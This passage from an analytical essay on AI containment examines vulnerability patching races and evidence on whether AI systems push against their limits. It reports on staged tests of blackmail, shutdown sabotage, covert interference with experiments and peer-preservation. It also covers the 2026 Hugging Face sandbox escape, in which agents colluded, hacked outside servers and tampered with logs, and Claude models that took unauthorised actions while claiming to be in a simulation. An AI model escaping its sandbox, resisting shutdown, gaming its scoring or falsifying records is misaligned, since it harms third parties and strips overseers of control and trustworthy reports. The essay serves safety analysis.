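That would matter most during rapid progress, because benchmarks often show what works in capability research but cover only the measurable part of safety research. The balance between the two would change if developers learned to turn vague worries about oversight into problems that agents can score.

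### Auditing old models with new tools

Coverage is hard to measure because nobody can count undetected misbehaviour. EleutherAI proposes to estimate it later, by keeping old models and re-examining them with better tools. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour on 2.5 percent of a model's tasks. Six months later, new tools find it on 3.8 percent of the same tasks, and later audits find it on 4.2 percent and then 4.3 percent. If the figure levels off there, the true rate was probably a little over 4.3 percent, and the original audit caught slightly less than 60 percent of the misbehaviour.

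Repeating this for each generation would show whether coverage was rising or falling. If the first audit caught 60 percent for one model, 50 percent for the next and 40 percent for the one after that, oversight would be falling behind, even if the rate developers reported at the time never changed.

There is some evidence that new tools find more misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's model cards, the reports published with its new models, include scores from an audit toolkit called Petri. EleutherAI followed individual models through successive cards and found that their scores for misaligned behaviour tended to get worse as the toolkit improved, although the models hadn't changed. The AI judges that assign the scores also changed, so stricter grading may explain part of the decline.

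Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of security tests, which found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. The search had missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth case among them, from January. It then searched about 481 million records, of which an initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further cases as serious.

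That is the levelling-off that EleutherAI hopes to see, but it was found for only one kind of incident, which tends to leave clear traces such as internet addresses. Claude was also reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models, so the second search might not have exposed a blind spot they shared. Auditors could test for this by giving checkers from several companies the same set of known failures and counting how many they all missed. If that number were much higher than independent errors would produce, the extra checkers would add little.

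Levelling off can also mean that the tools have stopped improving. Auditors could check for this by hiding newly invented kinds of misbehaviour among the old records and seeing whether the tools find them. This all requires companies to preserve each model's weights, the tools used to audit it and a fair sample of its work. The work is hard to preserve because agents often search the web, and the pages they saw may have changed.

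Auditors will always learn late what they missed. If it takes a year of better tools to find out, AI time horizons will have grown about tenfold by then at today's rate. EleutherAI suggests that companies could use older, better-tested systems to develop new AI and hold back the newest ones. A company that did so would know more about the systems doing its research, but would lose much of the speed that led it to use AI for research.

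## Are security holes fixed faster than they can be used?

An AI system that evaded its monitors would still need a way into computers its operators hadn't given it access to, and software flaws often provide one. The containment limit should rise if AI helps defenders fix flaws before anyone can use them, but it may fall if AI mostly helps people find flaws and the fixes lag behind.

### What happened to Firefox

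The best evidence for the defenders comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 helped it find 22 security flaws. An early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 more, and Mozilla fixed all 271 in one April release, Firefox 150. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can at last find them all.

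Mozilla's engineers reason that attackers have had the advantage because an attacker needs only one flaw. As long as skilled people could find flaws that automated tools missed, an attacker could spend months of expert labour on a single one, and no defender could afford to search everywhere that carefully. A model that finds whatever an expert can find makes the whole search cheap. The engineers had seen no kind of flaw that people could find but Mythos Preview couldn't. They had also seen none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, which they attribute to Firefox being built in parts that people can understand. They concede in a footnote that AI-written code may outgrow human understanding, in which case flaws could multiply as fast as AI finds them.

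Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about two thirds of them with AI. It rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. An attacker would usually have to combine several flaws to get into a computer, because Firefox confines each site to a restricted process. Mozilla also doesn't normally check whether a given flaw would be usable in practice.

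The engineers also learned from the AI's failures. In its logs, they saw many attempts along a route that human researchers had used before, all of which failed because Mozilla had since changed the browser's design. Such redesigns protect against flaws that nobody has found yet, so they don't depend on fixing each flaw before an attacker uses it.

### Whether the supply of flaws is running out

If defects are finite and Mozilla is finding most of them, its monthly bug counts should jump and then fall. Checking this takes care because Mozilla used to group many bugs under one CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws. In Firefox 150, three CVEs covered 316 bugs. According to a note in Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), every bug now gets its own CVE. Antipov (2026), in *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*,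 reports that this was already the case for Firefox 157 in September, so the number of CVEs this autumn should be close to the number of bugs.

Mozilla has also released a new version every two weeks since September, so a month's figure now has to combine at least two releases. In October, Firefox 158 fixed 77 flaws (窓の杜, *「Firefox 158」が正式公開*, 2026) and Firefox 159 fixed 167 (Clubic, *Firefox 159 est là et corrige 167 failles de sécurité*). In November, Firefox 160 fixed about 100 (マイナビニュース, *「Firefox 160」を試す*, 2026), the small update 160.0.1 fixed two more (Mozilla, *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1*, 2026), and Firefox 161 fixed 110 (IBTimes Australia, *Mozilla Releases Firefox 161 With Per-Site VPN Rules, One-Click Fire Button*, 2026). The table adds these up and takes the earlier months from Mozilla's own chart, as transcribed by Willison (2026).

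| Month | Security bugs fixed in Firefox |
|---|---|
| Average month in 2025 | 22 |
| January 2026 | 25 |
| February 2026 | 61 |
| March 2026 | 76 |
| April 2026 | 423 |
| October 2026 | At least 244 |
| November 2026 | About 212 |

April's total exceeds the 258 bugs Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. By November the monthly count had halved, which fits Mozilla's claim, but it was still about ten times the 2025 monthly average. At that pace, it would return to the 2025 range after three more halvings, or about 21 months.

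Relying on that pace would be rash. The number of flaws fixed did not decline over the five main releases from late September to late November, which fixed 76, 77, 167, about 100 and 110. A reader's comment under OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 151* (2026) quotes a figure of 154 for that release in May. If that figure is right, the count may have dropped soon after April and then risen again. The share of high-severity flaws was also nearly unchanged, at 66 percent of the 271 in April and 65 percent in Firefox 159.

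Monthly counts are an imperfect test because they depend on how hard people look for flaws as well as on how many are left. The 2025 counts were low even though the browser had hundreds of undiscovered flaws. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, partly because software makers don't have to create entries for flaws they find themselves.

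According to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026), Mozilla's staff reported 102 of the 167 security flaws fixed in Firefox 159, independent researchers 24, and OpenAI 41, all of high severity. Mozilla credited 34 of OpenAI's to Codex Security, an AI agent it had credited with none in the previous release. By then Mozilla had been searching its own code with leading models for about eight months. A newcomer could still find dozens of serious flaws, so there were probably many left.

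Mozilla and OpenAI could estimate how much is left from the overlap between their searches, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. If one search finds A flaws, an independent search finds B, and C are on both lists, the total is about:

A × B / C

Suppose the searches find 100 and 50 flaws. If 25 are on both lists, there are about 200 flaws in total, and 75 are still undiscovered. If only five are on both, there are about 1,000, and 855 are undiscovered. Two AI tools may tend to find the same easy flaws, which would make the estimate too low, but a low overlap would still be strong evidence against any claim that few flaws remain.

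### From a finding to a fix

After someone finds a flaw, people still have to confirm that it is real, report it to the software's maintainers, write and test a patch, and get users to install it.

Mozilla handles most of this itself. Its AI has to build and run a test that demonstrates each flaw, so there are "almost no false positives", engineer Brian Grinstead said in TechRadar's *Mozilla says Anthropic's Mythos Preview and other AI models helped it identify*. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and most copies of Firefox update themselves. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly.

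Project Glasswing tests that condition on software whose maintainers have fewer resources. Anthropic launched it on April 7 to help organisations use its models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects, which are often maintained by a few volunteers, and keeps a public ledger of the results. The table shows the results as of November 2.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
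| Findings | 37,966 |
| Listed individually in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,083 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Maintainers had fixed 0.6 percent of all findings, but most of the findings had never reached anyone who could fix them. Of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent. That share was 6 percent (97 of 1,596) in May, when *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) described an early version of the ledger. The share fell while the number of reports tripled.

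Validation is the first step to fall behind. On October 8, Anthropic said that it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws, had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. It then launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their own project and sort through the results. This gets reports out faster, but maintainers now have to check them as well as write the patches.

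Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, calls the outcome a staggering failure. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he notes that Anthropic recorded 11,813 new findings and 15 new fixes between September 8 and November 2. At that rate, maintainers would need about 49 years to fix the 4,866 reported flaws that were still open. That figure is so implausible that it may reflect how fixes are recorded as much as how quickly maintainers make them.

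The ledger certainly misses fixes. Garrity has tracked 442 CVE entries that he attributes to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, though entries and fixes aren't the same unit. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, more than the ledger's total, so the ledger must also omit many of the fixes companies make to their own code. Even so, at Garrity's average of 63 entries a month, the open reports would take more than six years to clear.

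Garrity also doubts the quality of the findings. Anthropic puts its true-positive rate at 94.2 percent, but the rate was much lower for curl, a widely used data-transfer tool. Anthropic sent 45 reports to curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg. Of the 34 in Garrity's count, Stenberg had rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine, so at most 44 percent were real. One project is a small sample, and curl may have fewer serious flaws left than most software. Unverified reports should also contain more errors than the ones Anthropic has reviewed. But a maintainer has to spend time on a false report before knowing that it is false, which Mozilla's automatic tests mostly avoid.

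Anthropic had not replied to Infosecurity Magazine's questions about the criticism when Poireault's article appeared. In its October statement, Anthropic had already acknowledged that findings were piling up faster than people could check them, which answers part of the criticism. The statement doesn't explain how the true-positive rate could rise while duplicates increased from two to more than 1,600.

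Garrity thinks that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else will find the same flaw and fix it. An attacker could find it too. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, have several times seen another researcher independently find a flaw that AI tools had already identified, so they now release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

### A race in which both sides speed up

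AI speeds up both attackers and defenders, but it doesn't speed up every stage equally. Suppose it makes attackers ten times as fast at finding a flaw and preparing to use it, and defenders ten times as fast at finding, checking and patching it, but installing the patch takes as long as before. The figures in the table are invented.

| Days from the start of the race | Without AI | With AI on both sides |
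|---|---|---|
| Attackers can use the flaw | 300 | 30 |
| The patch is ready | 230 | 23 |
| A firm that installs patches in 5 days is safe | 235 | 28 |
| A firm that installs patches in 90 days is safe | 320 | 113 |

The quick firm stays ahead of the attackers, but its margin shrinks from 65 days to two. The slow firm's exposure grows from 20 days to 83, even though its supplier's patch arrives 207 days earlier. Equal gains from AI can therefore leave one defender safe and another much worse off.

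Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's research that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. Publishing a patch can help attackers by drawing attention to the flaw. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update.

Some fixes are slow to get from developers to users. In October, developers fixed a serious flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. By the end of the month, two major distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, had not yet shipped the fix to their users, according to Hackaday. One researcher was already seeing what looked like someone searching for vulnerable machines, though nobody had reported mass attacks.

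### Record patches and few known attacks

Most large software makers are now fixing far more flaws than they used to. Hackaday (2026), citing the journalist Brian Krebs, reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October and nearly 1,100 in November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Attackers were known to be exploiting only one of the November flaws. A recent version of Chrome fixed more than 200.

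Attackers seem to use only a small share of known flaws. Of roughly 95,000 CVE entries created in 2026 by mid-November, about 200, or one in 475, were on the US government's list of exploited flaws. VulnCheck's separate list of exploited flaws included two of Anthropic's 442. Garrity takes this as evidence that the danger of AI-found flaws has been exaggerated.

That conclusion seems too quick. A low rate of exploitation would also result from successful defence, since few attackers will use a flaw that a maintainer fixes before anyone announces it. Lists of exploited flaws also omit attacks that nobody noticed. The rate also reflects how much work it took a person to turn a flaw into an attack, and AI is reducing that work. The low rate still helps slow organisations, because a hospital that can't install a thousand patches at once can start with those for the few flaws that attackers are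 using.

OpenAI has shown how cheap it is becoming to find usable flaws. In mid-October it used an unreleased model to scan the core of Linux and found 2,300 candidate flaws. It reproduced 1,700 of them and showed that 948 were usable. The total cost was about $1.2 million, or a little under $1,300 per usable flaw. Defenders have to deal with all 948, but an attacker who needed only one or two could easily afford them.

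OpenAI is reporting the flaws and submitting patches, starting with the most critical. During the ten days of the scan, other contributors patched more than 100 flaws of the same general type. At that pace, and doing nothing else, they would need about three months to patch 948 more. This matters for containment because many of the computers that confine AI agents probably run Linux, and the restrictions on an agent's account are only as secure as the software that enforces them.

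Defenders don't always fix a flaw before attackers can use it, even at Mozilla. On July 14, Mozilla (2026) fixed two critical flaws in Firefox for which attack code was already public, although it knew of no attacks. Attackers exploited a flaw in one variant of OpenSSH about a week or two after it became public, and the US cybersecurity agency gave federal departments three days to fix it.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

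Taking over a whole network usually requires many steps, so counts of flaws can't show whether an AI system could do it. AISI tests this with simulated company networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to compromise a small, weakly defended one. On December 1, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network, without human help, in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

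The designers had hardened this network and not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' hacking ability.

The conditions favoured the attacker in other ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, and no defenders were watching. A real security team might notice an intruder and cut it off partway through, but the test did not measure how often that would happen. Because the models started with extra access, their success also does not show that they could have broken in from outside. But an AI agent acting against its own operators would often begin with some access, so the error does not make the test much less relevant to containment.

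The result does undermine reliance on hardening alone. A company that secures its network carefully but doesn't monitor it should not expect it to withstand models like these. Defenders can use the same models, and at $168 a run a company could attack its own network every week for less than $9,000 a year. It would then need people, or AI that it trusted with broad access, to fix the security holes each attack exposed before the next one.

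### Weaknesses in the mathematics

A patch repairs a mistake in one program, but if the fault is in an encryption method, every program that uses the method may have to change. Both ends of each connection also have to agree on the replacement, and nobody can protect messages that an attacker has already copied. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. Three support the security of some methods, and the fourth describes a new attack that would need a quantum computer (The Record, December 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack doesn't break the new US standards but expects it to improve, and advised organisations to keep moving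 to those standards. NIST, the US standards agency, announced on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

Britain's cybersecurity agency said a separate, still unpublished set of discoveries concerns cryptography now in use. US officials urged a faster switch to the new methods that week, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Switching takes years, so an organisation can't wait for a working attack before it starts. AI could lower the containment limit in a single day by finding such an attack, but raising it again would take as long as replacing the old method everywhere. AI's proofs that some methods are sound help defenders choose the safest replacements.

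### Which defenders gain

AI helps defenders most if they own the code, have staff to check and repair it, and can update users automatically. Mozilla meets all three conditions, and its users gain without doing anything. Microsoft seems able to produce patches at a very high rate, but many of its business customers decide when to install them. Volunteer maintainers lag because reports reach them faster than help does. Hospitals, power companies and others that have to test updates before installing them may fall further behind attackers even when their suppliers do everything right.

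In the earlier example of software with 300 flaws, better tools on both sides eventually favoured defenders only if they fixed more than half the flaws they found. Firefox seems well above that threshold, and the open-source projects in Anthropic's ledger are far below it, even allowing for fixes missing from the ledger. An AI company's containment limit depends on both kinds of software, since its engineers may secure their own programs well but still run them on components that a few volunteers maintain.

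More money and staff for maintainers would probably help more now than better tools for finding flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI could also send a tested patch with every report, as OpenAI has begun to do for Linux. Maintainers would still have to review the patches, but reviewing a patch is usually quicker than writing one. Including a test that fails before the patch and passes afterwards would address much of Stenberg's complaint.

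Several figures would show defenders gaining on attackers. One is the cost of a usable flaw. If OpenAI repeated its Linux scan with the same model and each usable flaw cost $10,000 instead of $1,300, that would be evidence that the easy ones were running out, and the same result with a stronger model would be even better evidence. Another is the age of the code where flaws are found. Mozilla's early finds included a 20-year-old bug. If nearly all its new finds were in code written that month, it would have fixed most of the old flaws and would only have to keep up with the ones its programmers introduce. Mozilla plans to scan each change as engineers add it, which should make this easy to measure.

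The most direct measure would compare how long attackers take to start using a flaw after somebody finds it with how long the slowest tenth of users take to install the fix for the same flaw. The slowest tenth matters because the average delay could be short while thousands of organisations remained exposed.

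## Do AI systems push against their limits?

Unpatched flaws are much less dangerous if AI systems don't go looking for them. There are three kinds of evidence on whether they do. Researchers stage fictional scenarios in which misbehaviour would benefit the model, and adjust them until it misbehaves, so the results are better evidence of what a model might do than of how often it would do it. Developers test each new model, which allows comparisons between models, but the models may recognise the tests. There were also real break-ins in 2026, but these are harder to explain because nobody controlled the conditions.

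### Blackmail and shutdown in 2025

The best-known staged scenarios come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), in which AI models worked as agents in fictional companies and some faced replacement. According to the findings quoted in MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, models from every developer at least sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. In a more extreme version, most of the models were willing to take actions that would lead to someone's death. But the scenarios left the models no harmless way to succeed, and a model that puts its goal ahead of a person's safety in that situation won't necessarily look for chances to do so.

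Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test. It gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a follow-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suspected that the model didn't know whether finishing the maths or allowing the shutdown mattered more, so they varied its instructions. They ran each version 1,000 times and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even just trying to save its work.

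| What Gemini 2.5 Pro faced | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| An instruction to allow any shutdown | 84% |
| An instruction that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| A shutdown that comes only after it has finished the maths | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. But Palisade found in its own follow-up that clearer instructions did not completely stop the resistance, and Google DeepMind confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than DeepMind's.

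This is good evidence against a strong survival drive, since a model that strongly wanted to keep running would be unlikely to stop resisting shutdown just because the wording changed. It doesn't rule out a weak drive. A thousand runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3 percent, and Gemini's reasoning often suggested that it thought the shutdown message was part of a puzzle.

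One critic objected in the comments that the model was doing what instrumental convergence predicts, because it resisted shutdown to finish its task. An instruction can stop that behaviour, but nobody can list every harmful shortcut in advance. A defender of the study replied that trying to finish this task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and is enough to explain the results. Both points seem right, and trying to finish a task is enough to cause problems for containment.

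### Newer models in staged scenarios

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of runs. However, newer models may have been trained on descriptions of the test, and researchers who look for new failures still find them.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested 12 models as agents in a fictional AI company. The agent's files showed that it had objected to an experiment because the experiment would stop a model from expressing a withdrawal of consent, and that its managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of those it did so secretly, for example by making the experiment do nothing and then reporting a normal result. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, interfered secretly once.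 The other ten models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs, but many did so openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of its 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven.

Here the agents obstructed a task rather than trying to finish it, because of an objection nobody had asked them to act on. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports similar behavior in eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted to protect another model, although no user had given it that goal. The methods included disabling shutdown and copying out a model's weights.

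These results are the best evidence that models can act on goals of their own, but they don't show how common that is. Lynch and colleagues tuned the scenario partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also wrote the objection into the agent's history, so the model may have been playing a character who would object. In 12 of Gemini's 20 runs, its output mentioned that it might be in a test. It acted secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but 20 runs are too few to show whether the suspicion made a difference.

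*Model Incrimination* argues that behaviour alone cannot establish misalignment, because a confused model may do the same thing as a hostile one. It proposes listing the possible causes of an action and then investigating them, much as Google DeepMind did by changing the shutdown instructions. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* adds that deliberate searches for bad behaviour don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

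### Tests with no solution inside the sandbox

Developers' tests are more useful for comparing one model with the next. After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic built several tests that recreate parts of them. In some, an agent can finish its task only by probing or breaking out of its *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment. In another, a hacking exercise, the only solution lies outside the systems the agent is supposed to attack. Anthropic reports that in the hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

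Training may have made the newer models less willing to do harm, or they may have become better at recognising the test. Suppose a model always behaves when it recognises a test, which happens in a share s of runs, and otherwise does harm at a rate b. Testers then observe a rate of:

(1 − s) × b

A newer model could score 30 percent with different levels of willingness to do harm (b), depending on how often it recognised the test. If it never did, b would be 30 percent, less than half the 80 percent that Mythos 5 appeared to have. If it recognised the test in half the runs, b would be 60 percent. If it did so in about 63 percent of runs, b would be 80 percent, the same as Mythos 5 appeared to have.

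Models could be recognising simulations on that scale, since Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced such suspicions in 60 percent of its runs in the fictional company. But the newer Claude models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so recognising a simulation did not reliably stop them from doing harm. Better training therefore probably explains at least part of the fall, and the newer Claude models' rate on real systems could be lower than 30 percent.

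A model that suspects it is being tested may behave unusually well if it thinks someone is judging its conduct, but suspicion can also make it behave worse. If it thinks it is in a hacking exercise, it may treat every computer it can reach as part of the exercise, and something like this happened in the real incidents.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agents had no internet access and were supposed to work in isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited weaknesses in a shared internal service to exchange messages and get online, then broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs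 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the records at its offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

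The agents escaped to pass the test. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the required way. Within hours the agents had worked out the hidden text for any task, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scoring worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave this as a reason, and it was the main reason for about 60. OpenAI's version of the program didn't actually check their methods, so they could have passed by handing in the text they already had.

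All the agents worked in similar sandboxes and so had similar opportunities to get out, but mainly those stuck on a task looked for a way to do so. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. The comparison is imperfect because an agent with a hard task also runs for longer and has more time to find the board.

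Of the same 100 agents, 66 showed an interest in gaining credentials or control of shared systems that went beyond passing the test. Some stopped working on their own tasks to collect access that might be useful to the group, and others gave up their chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group. The agent that had started the message board handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of others. An agent's objective normally ends with its task, but here the second agent continued the first one's objective after the first had stopped.

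Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but this rarely stopped them. A few refused to take part. None alerted a person, and at most six considered doing so. At least a fifth showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the records contained false entries, all apparently small trials. The agents wanted to fool the scoring program and seldom mentioned hiding from people.

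These findings about motives are provisional. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They had little time to check how it classified the agents' reasons. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any important removal.

### How OpenAI noticed

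OpenAI missed early signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in July did not know how serious this was. Repairs after the outage happened to wipe the messages. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way to communicate. A security alert led investigators to the agents on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

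OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, which would give them less to gain by escaping.

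In a later test based on the incident, running models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software could also make them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

### When the sandbox was already open

The four Anthropic incidents also began with hacking exercises. The models had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target and were told they had no internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open, so they could reach real computers without breaking out of the test environment. OpenAI reported a similar error in tests that the same outside company, Irregular, ran on its models. The name of a fictional target in those tests matched a real internet address.

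The Claude models reacted differently to being online:

- *Claude Opus 4.7* recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional one.
- *An internal research model* checked at length whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It stopped its attack when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on.
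- *An early version of Claude Opus 4.6* broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.
- *Claude Mythos 5* published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then used access gained from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely took such statements at face value, but later decided it shouldn't have. Its researchers reran the model from different points in the incident, with stronger evidence that the systems were real. Mythos 5 became more likely to admit that it might do harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies that saw the same computer output without the rest of the exercise were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model's belief that it was in a simulation therefore seems to have been partly an excuse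 to carry on.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and uses the term recklessness for a willingness to do harm for the sake of a task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic discovered the incidents only when it searched old records.

Since then, Anthropic has isolated its test environments better, extended its monitoring and set stricter rules for outside testers. METR is investigating the incidents independently. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would still have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

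An open connection doesn't fully explain such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Axios reports that Meta's models have also hacked real systems during testing.

### The European Commission's response

The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December but may wait until January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* of December 4. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only asked for information. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission could fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

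The Act has exemptions for research, and some lawyers think it doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules don't apply during tests, but says they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If that reading holds, companies will have a stronger legal reason to secure their test environments, which the OpenAI and Anthropic agents escaped.

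### Whether training can remove the behaviour

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training older Claude models to behave better in staged dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of runs, averaged over three tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 percent.

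A different kind of training did equally well with one twenty-eighth of that larger amount of data. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Although the model itself faced no temptation in the examples, it behaved better when it later did. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped. In one experiment, it cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

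Training on scenarios that closely resembled the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits, so it could hide a problem without removing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5.

Anthropic's assessment of its 2026 incidents is less encouraging. Tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. This is consistent with the May results, which showed that good training can carry over to new situations, but not that it usually does. Opus 4.7, for example, attacked a real company even though it came after Claude models had stopped blackmailing people in the test.

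Training can also make AI systems more likely to push against their limits. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment during one of the training runs behind its research model, and that training then rewarded this kind of cheating. Anthropic looked for a similar cause of biased reasoning and did not find one, but it found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced the problem on a test the model had not trained for.

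Such training may account for some of the fall from 80 to 30 percent in Anthropic's hacking exercise, but 30 percent is far too high for operators to rely on training alone. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction came from changing the model's instructions and surroundings. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest operators shouldn't wait for better training before tightening other controls.

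### What is left of the no-drive argument

The claim that AI systems have no goals that favour escape looks wrong. When a task was impossible and a way out existed, the goal of passing a test was enough to favour escape. The claim that they have no lasting goals of their own is better supported, because investigators found no independent plan in the real incidents. But the staged experiments show that models can act on objections and loyalties nobody gave them, and the Hugging Face agents kept a project going by passing it from one to another.

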